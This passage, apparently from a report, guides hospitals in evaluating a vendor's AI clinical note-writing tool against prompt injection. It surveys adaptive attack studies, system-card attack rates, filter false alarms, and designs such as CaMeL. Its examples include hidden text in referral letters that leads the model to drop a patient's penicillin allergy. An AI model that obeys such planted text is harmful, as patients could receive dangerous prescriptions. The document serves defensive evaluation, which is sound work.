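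Later studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though sometimes by a smaller margin. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model. On average, the highest attack success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks on three of the defences, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, succeeded up to 50% of the time, well below the 71% to 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported for the same three. The two teams used different attacks and models, so a buyer should not treat either set of figures as a fixed property of the defences.

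A good score on one fixed test set does not guarantee a good score on another. *PIArena* (2026), which describes a common platform for such tests, found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. Only a filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, prevented any leaks, across 15,000 attacks. The researchers also attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings on. All three leaked every secret, although Claude took longer than the others.

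The strongest current models do better, but some attacks still succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it at most 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker used the full budget. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, so the test report has to state how much effort the attacker made.

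### Attack rates in developers' system cards

A hospital that can't get a test of the product may be able to find a test of the underlying model. Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model and how they tested it, and some include attack success rates. The figures below are for three Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

| Model | Setting | Attack success rate | Reported by |
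|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser, no safeguards | 31.5% per attempt | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt | VentureBeat |
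| Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | General benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |

The results vary widely with the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding, but persistent attackers usually succeeded when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Most of Opus 4.8's protection in the browser came from safeguards around the model. A hospital vendor that uses the same model may not have those safeguards switched on, so the hospital should ask.

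The model being tested may not be the one that answers. In the products Anthropic tested, some requests to Fable 5.1 trigger a safety filter that passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic included this behavior in its prompt injection tests, which makes them more realistic for users of those products. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in the tests ran on the older model. If Tarnwell's product handled blocked requests differently, Anthropic's figures would not apply to it.

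OpenAI has published less detail. According to VentureBeat, the card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for prompt injection, based on known attacks through connectors (links to outside services). GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for the older GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, successful attacks rose from about 2 in a thousand to 37 in a thousand.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked, but that attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. Tarnwell's tool reads outside letters, so the rate for outside content is more relevant.

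Buyers should read the detailed results as well as the summary. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic disclosed the decline, but according to Simula it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. The analysis found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

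Even a detailed system card can't provide Tarnwell's attack success rate, because Tarnwell adds its own instructions, connects the model to the EHR and gives it long letters from outside. Anthropic measured how often a model follows an injected instruction while coding, using tools, operating a computer or browsing the web, but not how often a note-writing tool leaves out an allergy.

The real rate could be higher than the supplier's figure if Tarnwell uses an older model or lets the tool open every patient's record, or lower if Tarnwell strictly limits what the tool can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about its tests of whether the model behaves as intended: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

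A supplier's figure still helps spot a weak model before anyone pays to test the whole product. Tarnwell should have a good reason for picking a model if the alternative resisted far more attacks in a comparable test.

### Who chooses the tester

In the simplest arrangement, Tarnwell chooses the testing firm, pays it and sees the report first. The firm wants to be hired again, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing Tarnwell. Hospitals can weaken this incentive by choosing the firm themselves or by giving Tarnwell a list of acceptable firms. Tarnwell can still pay, as long as it can't narrow the test without the hospitals' agreement.

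Tests by a developer's own staff have some value. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. Its staff have better access to the model than most outsiders, and the company disclosed at least one bad result, a 78.6% success rate for attacks on its own model. But a hospital cannot tell which results a developer left out or how hard its staff tried to break the model.

The method of a test matters more than who paid for it, though knowing who paid helps a hospital decide how closely to check the method. The Opus 5 case does not show that independent testers are always more reliable than commissioned ones. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios, while wunderwuzzi concentrated on a single line of attack and might not have written about it if it had failed. Outsiders can also have commercial motives. Mindgard, for example, stood to gain from news coverage of its attack on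 Doctronic's chatbot.

Tarnwell will also want to edit the report before customers see it. It has good reason to remove the wording of successful attacks and confidential details about its suppliers, but it should not be able to remove the number of attempts, the success rates, the limits of the test or the flaws that remain unfixed. The testers can mark each removal and confirm that the remaining text is a fair account.

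A vendor can also mislead buyers without editing anything, by commissioning three tests and sharing only the best result. The hospital should ask for a list of every outside test from the past year, including any that the vendor stopped early.

### When a result expires

If Tarnwell's supplier replaces the model in January, the November report will no longer describe the product hospitals are using. The same is true if Tarnwell rewrites its instructions, loosens a filter, connects a new source of records or lets the tool do something new. Some of these changes may improve security, but nobody can know without testing, as the decline from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows.

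Models change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.1's successor on November 9, ten weeks later. A yearly test would soon be out of date for a vendor that adopted every new version, and hiring a team of testers every ten weeks would be unrealistic.

A sensible compromise is to save the attacks from each full test and rerun them whenever the model or configuration changes, which software can do in a day or two. A fixed test set works well for this, because old attacks that start working again are a clear warning. If the old attacks all still fail, Tarnwell has found no sign of a decline, but it has not shown that the new version resists new attacks. A major change, such as allowing the tool to send messages, calls for another full test.

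Test results also become outdated even when the product doesn't change. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* used AI models as attackers and found that the target models resisted stronger attackers less well, and that keeping a database of successful strategies helped the attackers further. Tarnwell's tool could therefore become easier to break just because attackers have better software. No study has established how long a result remains useful, but AIUC-1's three-month cycle fits the pace of these changes better than HITRUST's yearly one.

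### Objections to requiring these tests

Good testing is expensive, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, and the cost is hardest on small vendors. Tarnwell can spread it across its 60 hospital customers, so a hypothetical $90,000 test would cost $1,500 per hospital. Vendors can also match the amount of testing to the possible harm, since a tool that only drafts notes needs less than an agent that sends messages or changes records. Automated attacks are cheaper, but the competition results suggest that they would miss some weaknesses on their own.

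A shortage of skilled testers is harder to solve. Few people are good at attacking language models, and fewer of them can also judge which errors in a draft note would hurt a patient. Pairing a tester with a pharmacist or physician helps with that judgment. But if every hospital demanded a test next year, many would probably receive reassuring reports from people who didn't know how to attack the product. It makes more sense to test the products that can do the most damage first, and to ask every testing firm for evidence that it has broken similar systems.

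There is also no common benchmark. Nasr and colleagues found no unified procedure across the defences they examined. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* adds that adaptive attacks are difficult to compare because researchers have rarely released reproducible versions. The paper's own attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, while an existing automated attack succeeded in 2 of the same 80. If Tarnwell's report and a competitor's give different attack success rates, a hospital therefore can't assume that the product with the lower rate is safer.

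Independent adversarial testing can compare two products if the same testers spend the same amount of time trying to cause the same list of harms with each. A single public benchmark would make this easier, but vendors would soon tune their products to it, so the testers would have to keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly.

The last objection is that describing weaknesses helps attackers. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their results would have been more dangerous, because developers would have kept building defences that only appeared to work. That is a strong argument for publishing research on methods that many companies use, but Tarnwell's customers need only a confidential summary.

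Disclosing unrepaired findings is difficult because Tarnwell may be unable to remove a weakness completely, and a summary sent to 60 hospitals could leak. The hospitals still need to know about the weakness, because their physicians sign the notes. If hidden text can still remove an allergy from a draft, a hospital that knows this can tell its physicians to check the allergy list in the EHR before prescribing.

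## Protection while the system is running

A physician who checks the allergy list before prescribing can catch an error after a hostile letter has fooled the model. Tarnwell and its customers can add other runtime protection before and after that point. Some measures estimate whether a letter is hostile, while others limit the damage whatever the letter contains. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, calls the first kind probabilistic controls and the second deterministic controls. It suggests combining them and warns against relying on detection alone.

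### One letter's route through the tool

Suppose the referral letter with the white text arrives again. The patient's penicillin allergy is in both the letter and the EHR's allergy list. Tarnwell has installed all of the measures below, which act roughly in the order listed.

| Measure | What happens to the letter | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | A filter scores the text before the main model receives it | Attacks that resemble known ones | New kinds of attack, and plain false statements |
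| Separating instructions from data | Software marks the letter as outside material, or a second model with no powers reads it | Some attacks if it only marks the text; new actions if a second model reads it | False or missing facts |
| Limits on reading and acting | The tool's account can open only this patient's record and cannot place orders | Leaks of other patients' records, and unsigned orders | A bad draft for this patient |
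| Output checks | Ordinary code compares the draft with the EHR's allergy list | The missing allergy and the amoxicillin order | Errors about facts the EHR doesn't hold |
| Clinician confirmation | The physician reads the draft and signs it | Errors the physician notices | Omissions from a draft that looks complete |
| Logging | The system records the letter, the model version, the draft and each action | Nothing at the time, but investigators can trace the cause | Harm that has already happened |
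| Alerts | Staff get a message when a filter, limit or check is triggered | Repeat attacks, if someone responds | Attacks that triggered nothing |
| Shutdown | Staff switch off the tool or one of its features | Further harm | Errors in notes already signed |
| Return to an earlier version | Tarnwell restores older settings or an older model | A weakness introduced by an update | A weakness the old version also had |

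For this patient, the output check is the most dependable safeguard. It is a few lines of ordinary code, so hidden text cannot change what it does. It would not help a new patient whose allergy appears only in the letter, because the EHR would have no allergy record to compare with the draft. For such patients, Tarnwell could run a plain word search for "allerg" in the letter and show each matching sentence beside the draft.

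Hospitals need to prepare for shutting the tool down or returning to an earlier version. Clinics must be able to write notes without the tool, and someone on duty at night must have the authority to switch it off. Tarnwell can restore the old model only if the supplier still offers it. Staff also have to recheck notes written before the shutdown, and they need a log of model versions to know which notes to check.

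### How often filters are wrong

Most filters are small models that developers train on examples of attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen that anyone can download, some after accepting a licence. Liu used three test sets, none of which contained medical material. Two simulate workplaces for agents: AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. The third, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers.

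The table shows six of the filters. The "wrongly flagged" column gives each filter's results at its default setting, first for AgentDojo and then for τ-bench. For the other columns, Liu adjusted every filter to flag 1% of harmless material.

| Filter | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
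| Wolf Defender | 0.9% / 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% / 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard did far better on BIPIA than on AgentDojo, and Liu found the likely reason in the filter's published training data, which included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The filter had learned what attacks look like in that kind of email and table. Its training data also contained most of the attacks used on τ-bench, but as short prompts. It caught those attacks no more often (52.1%) than the ones missing from the data (55.8%). A hospital should therefore ask how a filter performs on referral letters.

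An adaptive attacker would probably get past these filters more often than Liu's fixed attacks did. Liu did not test closed commercial services, so a vendor that uses one needs to supply other independent evidence. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested another off-the-shelf filter, LLM Guard, on deliberately difficult cases in which harmless text resembled an attack. The filter caught no attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate.

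*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a layered defence that wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless documents, mostly because they contained language that looked like instructions. Clinical letters from outside the hospital pose the same difficulty because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as "Stop warfarin five days before the procedure" and "please repeat the potassium in a week".

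*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following a helpful instruction in outside text, such as a request to log in before checkout. The filters ProtectAI and PIGuard had trouble telling these instructions from malicious ones, and agents that used either filter completed almost no tasks. A note-writing tool may be affected less, because it needs to report a letter's instructions more often than follow them, but it can't report them if the filter blocks the letter.

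### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hospital group's tools process 50,000 letters, results and messages a day, and 5 of them are hostile. The filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs:

- Real attacks flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alarms: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.75 ÷ 504.75 ≈ 0.9%

Staff would see about 500 false alarms a day and 5 real ones. At three minutes each, the alarms would take 25 hours of staff time a day, and people who find nothing wrong in a hundred alarms in a row will probably stop looking carefully. Reducing false alarms makes a large difference:

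| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 2,850 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 500 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 49% |

The figure of 5 hostile inputs is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real number. If the hospital receives one hostile letter a month, almost every alarm will be false even at the lowest rate in the table.

Tarnwell could save the staff time by having the filter block suspicious documents automatically, but then the tool would ignore about 500 harmless documents a day. Some of those would mention an allergy, so the filter could cause the omission it is meant to prevent. If the tool reads ten documents for each patient and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, about 10% of visits will have at least one document missing (1 − 0.99^10). The tool should at least tell the physician when it has skipped a document.

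A hospital may therefore be better off with a filter that misses more attacks but rarely raises a false alarm. At its default setting, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of Liu's 1,872 clean outputs. The 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is therefore about 0.16%, or 80 alarms a day in this example. Even when Liu loosened it to a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only about 61% of attacks. The filter would be a poor main defence but might be a reasonable extra one.

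Alerts from access limits are usually more informative. Tarnwell's tool does not normally need to open another patient's record during a visit, so staff should investigate every blocked attempt.

### Limiting damage with CaMeL

Willison (2025) calls filters that catch 99% of attacks useless for security, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. His article *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* explains an alternative, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL prevents outside text from choosing the system's actions and checks where information came from before each action, instead of trying to recognise attacks.

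Suppose a future version of Tarnwell's tool can send messages, and a physician asks it to send a summary of today's visit to the cardiologist named in a letter. In a CaMeL system, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the physician's request. It writes a short program that opens the letter, finds the cardiologist's address, summarises the visit and sends the summary.
2. A second model reads the letter and returns the address. This model cannot use any tools, so even if hidden text fools it, it can only return a wrong answer.
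3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a tag to each piece of information, recording its source and who may see it. The address came from an outside letter, so the software treats it as untrusted.
4. Before sending anything, the software applies a rule that the hospital has set, for example that visit summaries may go only to addresses in its directory. If the address isn't there, the software blocks the message or asks the physician.

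Hidden text that tells the tool to open every patient's record has no effect, because the program contains no such step. An earlier design by Willison also used two models, but an attacker could still have changed the cardiologist's address. CaMeL's tags and rules deal with that weakness.

They do not prevent the missing allergy. If the second model follows the hidden text and leaves penicillin out, the program runs as planned and delivers an incomplete list. The tag shows that the list came from the letter but not that it is wrong.

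*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the same limit for an agent that had to read a file and make the payment it described. An attacker who replaced the file's contents could redirect the money, and the paper treats such attacks as out of scope for this type of defence. The best-known structural defence would therefore protect Tarnwell's records much better than the accuracy of its notes, which depends more on the output check and the physician.

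### What the protection costs

Li and colleagues describe CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo as close to zero successful attacks with usefulness still high. Garby and colleagues independently reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found a larger loss of usefulness. With its rules switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary tasks (37.5%). It completed about twice as many with the rules off, but some attacks then succeeded.

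In two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack that Garby and colleagues examined, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan. The separation between the two models generally stops these attacks without any rules. A vendor could therefore report a low attack success rate even if it had never configured the rules, so a buyer should ask whether the rules were on during both the attack test and the usefulness test.

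AgentDojo also overstates how useful systems that plan everything in advance are. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, and that CaMeL became far less useful when every task required this. Clinical work often requires such changes, for instance when a letter mentions an earlier scan that the tool should then look up.

Several 2026 designs try to extend CaMeL or reduce its overhead. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) studies systems in which one agent delegates work to others. When an agent passes on text it treats as untrusted, the receiving agent can treat that text as a trusted request. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with a version that keeps instructions and outside data apart between agents.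 One of the five, GPT-5.5, resisted all of these fixed attacks without CaMeL, so most of the measured benefit was in older models.

In a separate test of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and the new version lowered completion by less than one additional point. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of these tests without additional security rules, so the figures don't include the effect of such rules, which Garby and colleagues measured.

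*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents kept at most 57% of their performance, and a malicious page could still lead them into an unsuitable branch of a legitimate plan.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps most sensitive data away from the model. The model receives a reference number and a short summary, and separate software checks each action the model proposes before fetching the real data and carrying out the action. On AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70% to 61%. The design would suit an agent that forwards documents or books appointments, but less so a note-writing tool, which has to read the letter and would get only a summary with text fields cut off at 512 characters.

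Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, a related design that Microsoft has released for developers. The software labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, then checks the labels before an agent acts. An experimental version is available in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, according to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*.

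FIDES is optional and still experimental, and Microsoft acknowledges its limits. If a developer forgets to label a source, the software treats that source as trusted. Once an agent has read something untrusted, everything it does afterwards normally counts as untrusted. Tarnwell's tool reads outside letters all day, so physicians could face constant requests for approval unless Tarnwell designed the rules carefully.

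### Physicians who sign without reading

Vendors can answer many of these concerns by pointing out that a physician signs everything. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this kind of safeguard by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

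The radiologists knew they were in a study, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, probably far more than with a product in clinical use. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often radiologists would be misled in ordinary practice, but it shows that expertise only partly protects against a confident wrong answer.

Clinicians do not approve everything they are given, though. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those before sending. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which access to drafts increased reading time and did not change replying time. In examples from that study, physicians made substantive edits.

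This evidence is encouraging for errors that a reader can see, because a physician can change a sentence they dislike. A missing allergy is harder to catch because nothing in the draft looks wrong. Physicians are more likely to notice an omission if the software points to it, for example with a note that the letter mentions penicillin and the draft does not.

More confirmation requests are unlikely to help. Microsoft argues that constant approval requests make people less vigilant, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that users who click through them may create an illusion of oversight. Tarnwell should save its warnings for unusual or dangerous actions and show where the information came from. The hospital can also check its logs to see how long drafts stay open before someone signs them. If physicians routinely sign two-page notes four seconds after opening them, the hospital should not count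 their signatures as a safeguard.

### Delay and extra suppliers

Every check adds a delay, and a physician waiting for a note will notice a long one. Comparing a draft with an allergy list takes almost no time, while using a second model to read outside text adds another model call. Tarnwell can screen letters when they arrive, often days before the visit, but it has to screen the conversation while the patient is in the room.

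A filter that runs as an outside service also receives the full letter. Its operator becomes another fourth party that handles PHI, so it needs a business associate agreement and could itself be breached. Most of the filters Liu tested are small, so Tarnwell could probably run them on machines it already uses. The logs also contain PHI, so Tarnwell needs to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

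CaMeL could reduce this exposure. Willison explains that the planning model's supplier sees the user's request but not the documents, which a smaller model on the user's own machine could read. A hospital could keep outside letters on its own network this way, although a physician's request may include a patient's name, which the supplier would see.

### Proof from the hospital's own installation

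A demonstration on Tarnwell's system does not show that the same protections are switched on at the hospital. The hospital should ask for a dated export of its own settings, including the model version, the filter's threshold, what happens to a flagged letter and everything the tool's EHR account is allowed to do. It can then compare the export with the configuration the independent testers attacked.

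It should then try the protections on invented patients in the live installation:

- For the access limits, staff make the tool's account try to place an order and open a second invented patient's record. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log. A single success shows that the limit is not working.
- For the separation of instructions from data, staff send several letters with a hidden line telling the tool to add the word "marigold" to the note. They need to repeat this because a model may ignore the line once and follow it the next time.
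- For the output check, staff submit a draft that omits an allergy recorded in the EHR and see whether a warning appears.
- For shutdown, staff switch off the tool and time how long it takes to stop at every clinic. Tarnwell then restores the previous version and shows which model is answering.

A filter needs a larger test, and Liu recommends measuring its false alarms on an agent's own material. The hospital could run 3,000 past letters through the filter inside its own installation, after checking that none is hostile. If the filter flags none of them, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 0.1%, or at most about 50 false alarms a day if the system handles 50,000 inputs daily. The hospital also needs test attacks in realistic letters to measure detection at the same setting.

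Staff should also find out what happens when a protection fails. If the filter crashes, Tarnwell's tool might stop reading letters or continue without screening them. Stopping is safer for an agent that sends messages, but a clinic might prefer that a note-writing tool keep working and display a clear warning. Tarnwell can show which its tool does by turning off the filter in a test copy with the hospital's settings.

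The hospital can use the logs to check whether the protections cover everything the tool reads. If the tool opened 50,000 documents last month and the filter scored only 41,000, the other 9,000 reached the model by a route the filter doesn't cover. Tarnwell should be able to identify that route, and the hospital should repeat the comparison whenever Tarnwell connects a new source of records.

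## How hospitals use these criteria in vendor reviews and contracts

A hospital has to weigh certificates, attack tests and checks on its own installation in one decision, often while a department is pressing to start using the product. In April 2026 the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of hospitals, insurers, device makers and health IT companies that advises the US government, published a voluntary guide to making that decision, with a review process, a questionnaire and sample contract terms.

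One of the guide's two co-leads, Ed Gaudet, heads Censinet, which sells software for managing vendor risk. The other, Samantha Jacques, works for the hospital group McLaren Health. A week after the guide was published, Censinet's *The Health Industry Playbook for Securing AI Third Parties* (2026) promoted it as "quickly becoming the benchmark". Censinet benefits from long questionnaires because it sells software to handle them, so a hospital should judge for itself how many of the questions it needs. But hospitals can use the guide without Censinet's software, and its warning about certificates is consistent with what SOC 2 and HITRUST assessors examine.

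### Seven phases, with the attack test after the contract

The Council divides the life of an AI product into seven phases:

- **Phase 0:** The department that wants the product explains what problem it would solve and whether ordinary software would do.
- **Phase 1:** Security, privacy and clinical staff question the vendor and read its evidence.
- **Phase 2:** Lawyers negotiate the contract and the BAA.
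- **Phase 3:** Staff install the product in a test environment, attack it, train users and release it in stages.
- **Phase 4:** The hospital monitors the product and rechecks it after every update.
- **Phase 5:** The hospital and the vendor respond to incidents together.
- **Phase 6:** The hospital retires the product, gets its data back and has the vendor destroy its copies.

In Phase 1, the Council warns against "relying solely on standard vendor questionnaires and security certifications". It argues that hospitals that do so may end up with products that later prove insecure, biased or unreliable.

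The hospital signs the contract in Phase 2 but doesn't test the product with attacks until Phase 3. If the test shows that hidden text changes one draft note in ten, the vendor has less reason to fix the flaw quickly because the hospital has already agreed to buy. A hospital can avoid this by making launch and payment depend on the test result. It could also test earlier if the vendor has a test environment, which the Council tells hospitals to ask about in Phase 1.

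The Council also wants hospitals to review products they already use, because AI features often arrive in updates that nobody treats as purchases. Tarnwell, for example, added order drafting in September 2026. Under the Council's sample policy, a hospital should re-evaluate a product when its intended use changes, so one that approved Tarnwell only for notes should review it again.

### Four levels of impact

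The Council requires more work when a failure could do more harm. Each level in the table adds to the requirements of the levels above it.

| Impact | Examples | Main additions to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Email autocomplete, meeting scheduling | Security and privacy review, user training, a plan for working without the tool |
| Medium | Decision support where the clinician decides, coding assistance | Plans for validation and monitoring, contract terms on updates and incidents |
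| High | Automated dosing recommendations, AI-driven triage | Formal evaluation results, bias assessment, tested fallback, full questionnaire |
| Critical | Diagnosis without physician review, AI-controlled insulin pumps | Documented safety case, alerts and escalation plans, independent assessment "considered" |

Tarnwell's tool looks like a medium-impact product, because a physician reviews and signs everything it drafts. But the Council also offers a scoring method, in which the hospital scores a product from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions. A reviewer might give the tool 3 for the harm a wrong output could do, 2 for its influence on clinical decisions, 1 for autonomy, 3 for the sensitivity of its data and 1 for the risk of bias. The total is 10, which is in the high-impact range of 9 to 12. The Council tells hospitals to use the higher level when the two methods give different levels.

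A slightly more lenient reviewer could give 2 points for harm and 2 for data. The total would then be 8, which would keep the tool at medium, and the hospital wouldn't need to send the full questionnaire. A vendor can therefore avoid many questions by describing its product as "just documentation". Reviewers should score the worst plausible result of an attack, such as an allergy missing from the record, rather than the typical error.

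Under the Council's requirements, a hospital need only consider an independent assessment of a critical product, even if the product is software that controls an insulin pump. The sample contract also requires a yearly SOC 2 Type II report for critical products, but the auditor may never examine the model.

### The questions and what they leave out

The Council lists 25 standard questions for any vendor that handles patient data and 69 more about AI. The standard questions ask for certificates, a recent penetration test summary and a BAA. AI question 9 is "What controls prevent data poisoning or adversarial inputs?" and question 21 is "How are prompt injections and adversarial attacks mitigated?"

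Both ask the vendor to describe its defences. Tarnwell could truthfully answer question 21 by writing that it filters incoming text, marks outside letters as untrusted and tests for adversarial robustness. A competitor whose filter misses most attacks could truthfully give the same answer. A prompt under question 21 asks the vendor to explain its robustness testing, but not how many attacks were tried or how many succeeded.

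A hospital can fix this with one follow-up request for the test report, including the version tested, the attackers' effort and the attack success rate. Without such evidence, the hospital depends on the vendor's honesty, and DeepDelver's account included a penetration test that was claimed in the answers but never carried out.

The list could also be shorter. Questions about warranties, data ownership and data retention after the contract ends appear in both sets. A hospital that has read a vendor's SOC 2 or HITRUST report can take some answers from it, such as those on access logs or multi-factor authentication, and spend the time saved reviewing the model.

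### Testing before launch and the missing pass mark

The Council tells hospitals to list, before launch, the ways someone could attack the product in their own setting. For note-writing tools, its examples include instructions spoken aloud during a visit. The hospital then runs adversarial tests against the prompt injection routes it has found. It also checks the filters, confirms that the tool has only the permissions it needs, and makes sure that notes are validated before they enter the EHR. The Council says periodic adversarial testing must continue after launch.

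This improves on a certificate because the hospital tests the product with its own settings, but the Council sets no pass mark for the result. Its sample policy leaves the approval criteria to each hospital on the grounds that minimum requirements will differ. The guide's percentage pass marks, such as 80% on quizzes, are for staff training. The sample contract includes a 99.9% uptime guarantee and a blank for minimum accuracy, but no line for a maximum attack success rate.

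Each hospital should decide the highest attack success rate it will accept before it sees the test result. Otherwise, a project team that has spent six months on the installation will be tempted to accept whatever rate the test finds, even 9%. A single national limit would make little sense, because attack success rates depend so much on the test.

Some limits can be absolute. If Tarnwell's tool opens another patient's record even once in testing, an access control is broken, and the hospital should not launch the tool until Tarnwell repairs the control. For harms that depend on the model's behaviour, the hospital could require that testers it trusts fail in all 300 attempts, which puts an upper bound of about 1% on the attack success rate. It might accept a higher rate for blank drafts than for missing allergies, because a physician can see that a draft is blank.

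### How a scoring rule lets certificates replace testing

The outputs of Phase 1 include a vendor scorecard and a recommendation to approve, approve with conditions or reject. The Council does not specify weights for the scorecard, but the weights can determine whether a certificate substitutes for a test.

Suppose a hospital gives certificates 50% of the score, adversarial testing 30% and runtime protection 20%. The pass mark is 65.

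| | Weight | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 50% | 100 | 70 |
| Adversarial testing | 30% | 20 | 80 |
| Runtime protection | 20% | 60 | 60 |
| Total | | 68 | 71 |

Vendor A's total is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 68, so it passes despite its very poor testing score. Its 30-point lead on certificates adds 15 points to the total, exactly enough to offset a 50-point deficit on testing. Certificates can therefore replace testing under this formula, though the hospital may never have decided that they should. A vendor with perfect certificates and 75 for runtime protection would pass with a testing score of zero.

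A minimum testing score of 50 changes the result because Vendor A then fails, however many certificates it holds, while Vendor B still passes. Changing the weights is less reliable. If testing counted for 50% and certificates for 30%, Vendor A would drop to 52 and fail, but in a closer case strong certificates could still make up for a weak test.

The same reasoning supports a minimum score for certificates or equivalent evidence of ordinary security. With the original weights, a vendor that scores 100 on testing and runtime protection needs only 30 on certificates to reach 65. Its model might resist every injection while its patient database is exposed to the internet. That would be a bad purchase, since ordinary break-ins are probably the larger risk for most hospitals.

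Hospitals should also score a missing test report as zero rather than leave the testing row out. If Vendor A refused to share its report and the hospital left out that row, the other two rows would give Vendor A 62 out of a possible 70, or about 89%. Vendor A would then beat Vendor B, which shared a good report, by hiding a bad one.

A reviewer who likes a product can raise its score from 45 to 50 so that it meets the minimum. This is harder to do if the hospital defines the minimum in terms of facts, such as an independent test of the current version within the past year, with every agreed harm below the hospital's limit. Not every purchase needs the same rule. A meeting scheduler that can't read patient records or send anything could reasonably pass on its certificates alone.

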